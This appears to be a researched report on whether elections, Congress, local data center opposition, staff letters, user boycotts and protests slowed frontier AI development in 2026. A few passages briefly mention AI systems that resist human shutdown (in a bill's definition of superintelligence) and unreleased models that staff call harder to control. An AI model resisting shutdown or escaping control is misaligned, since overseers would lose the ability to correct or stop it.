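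The Senate results don't support Newsweek's conclusion. Only two of the five Republican senators who lost had booster scores, which is 40%, not the 60% the article reports. Graham, who received much of the industry's money, was not one of the two.

A national swing against the president's party could have produced the House result even if AI had no effect. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and at least 259 in 2026. They also took 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In a swing that large, Republicans in closely divided districts lose first, whatever their views on AI. Many of the losers Newsweek names held such districts, including Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey. Prices and corruption were also prominent campaign issues. Newsweek counted while some races were undecided,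 so later losses could raise or lower the proportion.

A fairer test would pair boosters with other Republicans who had won by similar margins in 2024 and compare how much vote share each lost. If boosters lost two points more, for example, AI might explain the difference, provided the members of each pair were similarly loyal to Trump. Without such a comparison, the safest conclusion is that supporting AI didn't protect Republicans.

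The election may make politicians more responsive to public opinion about AI, even if AI decided very few races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear opposing voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

### What Congress, the White House and the states have done since

Congress had not passed a limit on frontier development by early December 2026, but its members had proposed several. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of the proposals in the table. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and argues that it would discourage innovation.

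| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Pace it could slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Capability and deployment |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place | Capability |
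| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Capability and deployment, but only in an emergency |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before deployment | Deployment |
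| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Deployment, after harm has occurred |

The scope of the Sanders–Casar bill's ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might not affect any system now in use if a system had to meet all the criteria, but it might cover models that already write code for AI companies if the first were enough.

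The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it has sponsors in both parties, but they may now disagree about what it should do. Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and wants new audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Most of the bill would add disclosure and audit requirements, but its emergency power also applies to a model's development and a company's internal use of it, as well as its release. Officials might hesitate to use that power because they would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent.

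Each of these bills needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so it would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would also need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to reach that threshold. Trump has opposed most measures that might hold the industry back. The Cato Institute expects federal debate to stall and states to act instead.

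Concern in Congress is greater than these numbers suggest. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model assigned the initial grades, and Amram checked the House less thoroughly than the Senate. A senator who takes the risk seriously may still want America to develop AI faster than China.

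Some members of Congress have a financial reason to hesitate to act on public opinion about AI. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that at least 106 members or their close family hold investments in AI, worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in total. At least 44 of them serve on committees that handle AI or related subjects. We can't tell from this whether the investments changed anyone's vote.

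In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. The group's director said a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control.

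So far, however, Congress has moved fastest against China. Leaders of both parties have supported adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill, and one version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. These limits could slow China's growth in computing power, but they wouldn't slow American companies. They fit the argument that competition drives policy better than the argument that public caution does. A longer American lead might make it safer for the United States to slow down later, or it might just increase the rewards of going fast.

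The White House has also acted mainly on chips since the election. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back after he resigned, and it did. Trump has not turned the September accord into binding rules.

In January, Democrats will gain the power to make executives testify, which they can use without Republican votes or the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Many have little to do with the pace of frontier AI. For instance, 37 House Democrats want the government to investigate Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. But hearings could keep public attention on AI between elections, when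 industries usually find it easier to win quietly. House Democrats may find it hard to agree on who runs the hearings, since some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI that would take over part of their work.

The states have had little time to respond. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and will control the whole government in six additional states. State legislators had already introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. A single large state could affect frontier development everywhere, because a company is unlikely to train a separate model for California. But governors in both New York and California have easily removed the strictest part of an AI bill.

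### Europe and China

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating AI, though not because voters demanded it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, over resistance from France and Germany, which wanted to protect their start-ups. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These rules could slow deployment in Europe, but the act doesn't limit how fast companies may train more capable models.

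China's leaders don't face competitive elections, yet they sometimes respond to public anger about technology. In 2020 a magazine reported that delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to break traffic laws, which outraged many readers. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 included protections for such workers. Since 2023 companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, largely so that the government can control the systems' output. The requirement doesn't apply to models that companies don't offer to the Chinese public, so it can delay a release without delaying the training of the next model.

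## Whether opposition to data centers slows AI development

Opponents of data centers have won far more often than people who want laws on frontier AI. They also threaten the buildings and electricity that frontier training can't do without. But a local objection slows frontier training only if four things happen:

1. Residents persuade officials to refuse or delay a data center, or they outvote them.
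2. A company would otherwise have built that data center, and on time.
3. The company can't get the same computing power soon enough in another way.
4. It then trains its next model with less computing power, instead of cutting back on something else.

Opponents now win nearly every local vote, but there is much less evidence that their victories reach frontier training.

### What neighbors object to

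Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly oppose one, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (May 2026). Only 53% oppose a nuclear power plant in their area, and that share has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Views seem to have changed fast. Among Virginia voters, support for data centers fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

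Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and about as many mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself, which could include concerns as different as lost jobs and human extinction.

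Ohioans seem to have worried most about money. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who already had trouble paying for everything and feared having to cut back more if electricity bills kept rising. Angela Huffman, who organized opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she isn't against AI. Austin Baurichter, of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, wants no more data centers anywhere in the world and would give up part of his internet connection for that, but he talks about drinking water rather than dangerous AI.

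A company that loses a data center to local opposition loses the same computing power whether its neighbors object to noise or to superintelligence, but their reasons affect what would satisfy them. Many opponents might drop their objections if the company paid for its own power and used less water, and it could then train its models as fast as before. After the November election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge along these lines, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

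### What voters and officials have blocked

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the more restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them for the election site Ballotpedia. They fall into these types:

| Type of measure | Number | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
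| Partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission or terms for a particular site | 6 | Nevada, Ohio | Defeated |
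| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), published in Newsweek, gives the same totals, though some other trackers count a few more measures. Only 20 of the 41 measures were bans or moratoria, and nine were advisory, including all seven in Illinois.

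About 266,000 people voted on the measures, and 77% of them favored restrictions, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for a group that supports the backlash. The 77% isn't a national estimate, because residents put most of the measures on the ballot by petition, which they are most likely to do where a project has already made people angry.

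Voters also punished officials. In Piqua, Ohio, three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta lost their seats in recall votes, each by at least 70%. In nearby Urbana, 73% voted to remove the mayor. Removals like these may also worry officials in towns that never hold a vote on data centers.

Many of the bans apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a threshold of about that size allows what the public thinks of as a normal data center but blocks giant "hyperscale" campuses. Few opponents were thinking about frontier training, but the limit they chose would exclude the kind of site it uses.

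Local officials had been restricting data centers for months before the election. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that officials adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026. Sarasota County, Florida, for example, stopped projects of 50 megawatts or more until at least July 2027.

States were slower to act. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reported that lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed a moratorium by March, but no state had passed one. Maine's legislature passed one in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. Four states acted within two months that summer. Governor Hochul paused large projects in New York by executive order.

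Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the power grid while the state audited its energy supply. He also told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centers, and the law firm Bracewell says this applies even to projects that have not asked to join the grid. Bracewell expected the permit pause to last until mid-December, when the grid operator, ERCOT, was due to finish its review.

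Abbott and Hochul both bypassed their legislatures, so each could end their own pause just as easily. But Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a "conditional" moratorium, and Conserve Ohio wants a 2027 constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts. The group had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

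### How much construction is late

The best-known count of blocked projects comes from Data Center Watch, which the political risk analyst Miquel Vila maintains at 10a Labs. He found that local opposition blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). The total for the first quarter of 2026 alone was about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

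The amount of investment disrupted is large even for this industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that investment in AI infrastructure is on track to reach $32 trillion by 2050. If that is the total for the next 24 years, spending would average about $330 billion a quarter, and opponents disrupted the equivalent of 40% of one quarter's spending.

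But much of the $130 billion might not have been spent on data centers even without opposition. In Upper Sandusky, 77% of voters approved a ban that stopped a project worth nearly $1 billion. The company behind it, Smartland Energy, planned to build a gas power plant and sell the electricity to a data center next door, but no data center company had agreed to build there. A count of blocked investment that includes such projects includes computing power that nobody had ordered.

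Speculative projects are very common. By April 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, mostly from data centers, although demand on its grid has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that 311 gigawatts of the requested capacity is illusory.

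SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tracks more than 6,000 data centers through permits, property records and satellite images. In the autumn of 2026, it used AI agents to help check each active moratorium against the records of thousands of projects. It found that only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late because of a moratorium, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The firm expects the United States to add 38 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026. Companies are already putting up buildings for 22 gigawatts of that and have financed most of the rest.

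Most moratoria stop new applications but leave existing approvals in place, and many cover areas where nobody was about to build. Michigan's 45 moratoria affect almost none of the capacity planned there. Google's campus in the state is on land that already had the right zoning. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data center from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply to it. A Pennsylvania township delayed a NorthPoint project because it adopted its moratorium before the developer had applied for approval. NorthPoint is still trying to build there.

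SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, which gives it a reason to be accurate, though these customers may also like to hear that construction is on schedule. The figure of 2.3 gigawatts leaves out the Texas permit pause and can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so if opponents deterred developers in 2026, most of the missing capacity would have been due in 2028 or later.

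A data center campus in New Mexico faces a serious delay. Oracle is developing it as part of Stargate, the building program that supplies OpenAI, and planned to power it with two dedicated gas plants. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under the pollution limits in their applications, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal officials then opened a full review. Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

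They say organized opposition slowed every step. But the opposition can't account for the whole two years, because the developers had chosen a site without enough gas and designed the plants to fall just below a legal threshold.

### What a loss would cost in time

How long would a loss of data centers delay frontier AI? Suppose that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year, and that opposition suddenly removes a share *f* of it. If growth then continues at the old rate, the delay is the time growth takes to make up the loss:

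$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)}{\ln g}$$

If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, losing 20% of it sets training back by ln 1.25 / ln 5 of a year, or about 1.7 months. Losing half sets it back by only about five months. SemiAnalysis counted a loss of 2.3 gigawatts out of 38 gigawatts of new American capacity, or 6%. If frontier training lost the same share, the delay would be about two weeks.

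Opposition would have a larger effect if it slowed the growth of computing power every year. If computing power grows fivefold a year, it reaches 25 times its present level in two years. With fourfold growth, reaching that level takes ln 25 / ln 4 = 2.32 years, or about four months longer. The delay lengthens over time, so a level due in five years would arrive nearly ten months late.

Better algorithms shorten these delays. Erdil and Besiroglu cited a rate at which the computation needed halves every nine months, which is roughly equivalent to multiplying computing power by a further 2.5 each year. The right-hand column includes this effect.

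| What happens | Delay in computing power | Delay with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 6% | 2 weeks | 9 days |
| One-time loss of 20% | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |
| One-time loss of 50% | 5.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Growth falls from fivefold to fourfold, for a level due in two years | 3.9 months | 2.3 months |

The numbers in the right-hand column are probably too low, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. If they have less of it, algorithms will improve more slowly.

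All of these figures rest on the assumption that frontier training loses the same share of computing power as data centers in general, but it could easily lose less. Data centers also run video streaming, social media and payment systems, and AI companies use many of their chips to answer customers' questions. A company short of chips could protect its next training run by limiting how much customers use its current models. The blocked data center would then slow deployment rather than capability gains. But the company would lose revenue, which could leave it with less to spend on training later.

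Opposition to data centers could also affect frontier training disproportionately. Some large runs need many chips on one campus, so a company that planned a run for a particular site might have to wait for that site even if the country had plenty of data centers elsewhere. The company would be delayed, but frontier development would stay on schedule if a rival's campus was ready.

### Ways around a refusal

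A developer that loses one site can look for another. Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio to report on the moratoria, guesses that they affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. That fits the American record so far, since most local bans don't stop a developer from building in the next county.

Whether opposition pushes data centers abroad is harder to assess. After the election, the Cato Institute warned that American communities might lose out, citing Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and Elon Musk's renewed talk of data centers in space. But Google might well have expanded in Malaysia anyway, and nobody can yet train a frontier model in space. Foreign sites also face obstacles that American sites don't, such as export rules on chips. If a company did move a training run overseas, it would still advance the frontier, and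 the United States would find the run harder to inspect or stop.

Companies can also build smaller sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest campuses face delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these would fit under Ohio's 25-megawatt limits. Small sites are well suited to running models for customers, which could free the big campuses for training. If developers learn to train one model across many small sites, as Barnett warns they might, the size limits will matter less.

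A company that makes its own electricity can avoid a pause on grid connections, though it still needs permits for its generators and often a pipeline, as Oracle learned. On-site power may give opponents more to object to, because neighbors who feared higher bills get a gas plant instead. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis said the firm would worry about a strict statewide moratorium that also blocked off-grid projects, and gave Texas as an example. The length of the Texas permit pause matters more than the number of local bans, because the pause nearly closes the whole state to developers, which a county can't do.

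Some companies gain from the restrictions. National Law Review predicts that finished data centers, and sites that already have approval and power, will become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Owners could then charge higher rents. A rich AI developer with its own data centers would hardly be affected, while a smaller rival that rents computing power might fall behind. In that case, opposition would concentrate frontier AI in fewer companies without slowing the leading developer much.

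### Shortages that public opinion didn't cause

Data centers were running late before most people had an opinion about them. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Sightline showing that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites another firm's estimate that perhaps half the projects due in 2026 would open late. Denning attributes the delays to both local resistance and trouble getting electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues think such estimates are far too high because they rely uncritically on developers' announcements.

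Many of the confirmed delays had little to do with protest. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building. In Denton, Texas, a project for CoreWeave fell behind because of bad weather, permits and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. The gas turbines that some companies want for their own power plants can take years to arrive. The supply of advanced chips is another limit. If chips are scarcer than buildings, blocking one data center may just send its chips to another.

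Delays like these overlap, so we can't add them up. If a developer has to wait 18 months for a turbine, a six-month moratorium during the wait adds no delay, and a two-year moratorium adds six months. If the turbine took only three months to arrive, the same two-year moratorium would add 21 months. Local opposition will therefore slow developers more if manufacturers catch up with demand.

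## Whether AI companies respond to staff, users and protest

People who want slower or safer AI have also put pressure directly on the companies that build it. Staff have signed letters and resigned, users have canceled subscriptions, and protesters have held hunger strikes outside company offices. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work on new models, though it is much less clear that any of this pressure caused the pauses.

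### What AI researchers think of the pace

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, including about 5% who chose much slower. About 27% chose the current speed, and about 38% chose faster progress, including about 16% who chose much faster.

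In the question, every project would slow down together, so fear of losing to a rival can't explain these answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of them apparently thought the benefits of AI were worth the risk, or that a slowdown wouldn't reduce it. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

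AI practitioners are also less negative about AI's effects than the public is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 212 members of the public with those of 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI. In responses from 2025, 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. For the longer term, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

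The two computer scientists recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people swap surveys, so neither the public sample nor the practitioner sample is representative. The members of the public who answered seem unusually hostile to AI, since only 57% of Americans told Ipsos in October 2026 that it was bad for society. Most of the practitioners were academics, and most lived in Europe, so the survey is weak evidence about staff at frontier companies.

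The survey suggests how self-interest might influence researchers' views. Among practitioners, 31% would let companies train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may earn more or advance faster if they can work more quickly. A researcher with stock in an AI company has a similar reason to oppose a slowdown.

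Many researchers at frontier companies expect AI to do serious harm and build it anyway. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, asked researchers off the record what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and they expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Some kept building it because they were optimistic about the long run, others because they thought the technology was inevitable, and others because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" themselves.

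Sun also describes a norm against caution. In Silicon Valley, she says, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label, and people admire whoever builds something disruptive. Very few people can build frontier AI, so it matters how many young researchers choose to work on safety, and that depends partly on what they consider respectable. She thinks this norm has affected technical safety research less, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers.

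### From Project Maven to *Pacing the Frontier*

The best-known success of staff protest at an AI company came in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage in a program called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the program and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, including Palantir.

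The Maven protest changed what Google did but probably delayed the military's use of AI very little. Its organizers had some advantages that people who want to slow frontier AI development lack. They wanted Google to drop one contract that earned it little compared with advertising. Giving up frontier training would cost Google far more.

In a 2025 open letter, more than 1,000 Amazon employees demanded no AI powered by dirty energy, no AI without a say for employees, and no AI for violence, surveillance or deportation (Molnar, 2026, *The World Is Already Resisting AI*). The first demand could have slowed the growth of Amazon's computing power if clean electricity was hard to find, but Amazon kept expanding its data centers.

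The most ambitious request came mostly from outsiders. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading company agreed to pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

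No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the six months after the 2023 letter, but that was mostly because new systems take a long time to build. Google was already training its Gemini models. The letter may have had more effect on politics than on model releases. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling AI an extinction risk, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already alarmed many people, so we can't tell how much the letter added.

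*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July 2026, asked for much less and attracted much more powerful signatories. It asked only for the government to support the tools that a coordinated slowdown would require, not for anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of its other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

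The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it was modest enough for people to sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or that it should slow down now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

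According to the letter, every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A conditional cooperator in Bicchieri's sense would see the situation this way, and some frontier researchers do openly favor a worldwide moratorium but keep working because they don't expect rivals to stop. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. That common knowledge could make it easier for others to say the same.

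OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing AI development, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The employees' letter is a poor test of whether companies give in to their staff, because executives and employees were lobbying the government together, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to change its training schedule to meet the request.

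OpenAI later offered something that might become one of the tools. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads $N$ pieces of text in order and, before seeing each one, gives the correct piece a probability of $p_i$. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

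A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI published its internal figures, which helps its competitors. Altman hoped that developers could agree on common limits.

Mowshowitz supports the proposal but discusses two problems with it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into pieces differently. Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns patterns from huge amounts of text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve much on GPT-4's perplexity,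 the limit might have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but most of OpenAI's other advances up to late 2025 would have gone ahead.

A limit based on perplexity might work better now, because pretraining is improving quickly again. Mowshowitz takes the recent figures as a sign that progress is accelerating, so there is no evidence yet that the letter or the proposal has slowed it.

### Staff who go further

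Employees risk little by signing a letter that their boss has also signed. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had warned colleagues about new model designs that might speed up capabilities while making models harder to understand, and had pushed for companies to cooperate more on safety. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher.

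OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for speaking out. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. The researchers feared that the firings had made others less willing to disagree openly.

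OpenAI did accept part of what they wanted. Its research leaders agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping frontier models easy to monitor. It also ran a pilot in which staff from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, except to information about model designs. Such access gives outsiders a better chance of noticing danger but doesn't let them stop a training run.

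Other employees spoke anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports the accounts of more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the companies had unreleased models far more capable than the public ones and harder to control. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

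OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements might slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back a model even if that cost it money, but neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report and had begun offering another model in ChatGPT the day before it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

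Politicians reacted faster than the companies. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares also fell below their IPO price in premarket trading that morning. If the report caused the fall, anonymous employees can hurt a listed company within hours, but big news about Nvidia the day before could also have moved AI shares.

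### Users who complain or leave

Users have won concessions from AI companies quickly when their requests were easy to grant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were angry, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-5 remained the default, and in February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed complaints. The users had kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, but OpenAI did not slow its development of new models, and they had never asked it to.

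At the end of February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon within hours. Campaigners called for a boycott of ChatGPT on moral grounds, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. The company kept the contract but added wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

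The boycott changed the terms of a contract and moved customers from one frontier developer to another. Anthropic could spend the money from its new subscribers on training, so frontier development as a whole had little reason to slow down. OpenAI released several more capable models before the end of the year. Scott Alexander had feared that shame would help less careful companies, but in this case it helped the one that campaigners considered more principled.

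A boycott would have a better chance of slowing AI if people gave up frontier chatbots altogether, or promised their money to any company that delayed its next model. But most users would find it a sacrifice to give up these chatbots, and people who promised their money would need a way to check that the company had really delayed the model.

Users have also tried ridicule. In 2025 people who disliked the AI features in Microsoft's products started calling them "Microslop". Molnar reports that Microsoft banned the word from the chat server for its Copilot assistant, which made the joke spread, and then shut the server down.

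### Hunger strikes, marches and attacks

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company give up the race to build more powerful AI. Two other men went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London to get its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. One of the men in London fasted for about a week and Reichstadter for about a month, but neither company agreed to the demands. In March 2026 about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking for a conditional promise like the one sought from DeepMind.

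A company that promises to stop if everyone else stops gives up nothing until its rivals agree. Company leaders have since come closer to making that promise. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would favor a pause if every company and country took part, and many senior researchers signed the staff letter that July. The protesters may have helped to make support for a conditional pause respectable, but the leaders could also see their own models improving, and they gave that as their reason.

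A hunger strike can put more pressure on an employer that needs the strikers' work. Mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, held a five-day hunger strike during a six-and-a-half-month work stoppage over a new contract, and devoted one day to the use of AI in mental health care. Their union is now campaigning for a California law that would ban AI therapy unless a licensed professional remains responsible for it. In Japan, a union petitioned a labor commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and won a favorable agreement.

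Both cases come from the AI Resist List, a database of resistance to the AI industry that Molnar describes. Its compilers looked for resistance, so it can't show how often such campaigns succeed. Most of the campaigns she describes concern working conditions, data centers or particular uses of AI. People who object to the training of frontier models rarely have a contract to negotiate or a service to withhold.

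Sun thinks this lack of bargaining power makes violence more likely. When American factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could negotiate over the new machines, but most office workers today have nobody to negotiate for them. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and someone else fired shots at the home of a local politician who had supported a data center.

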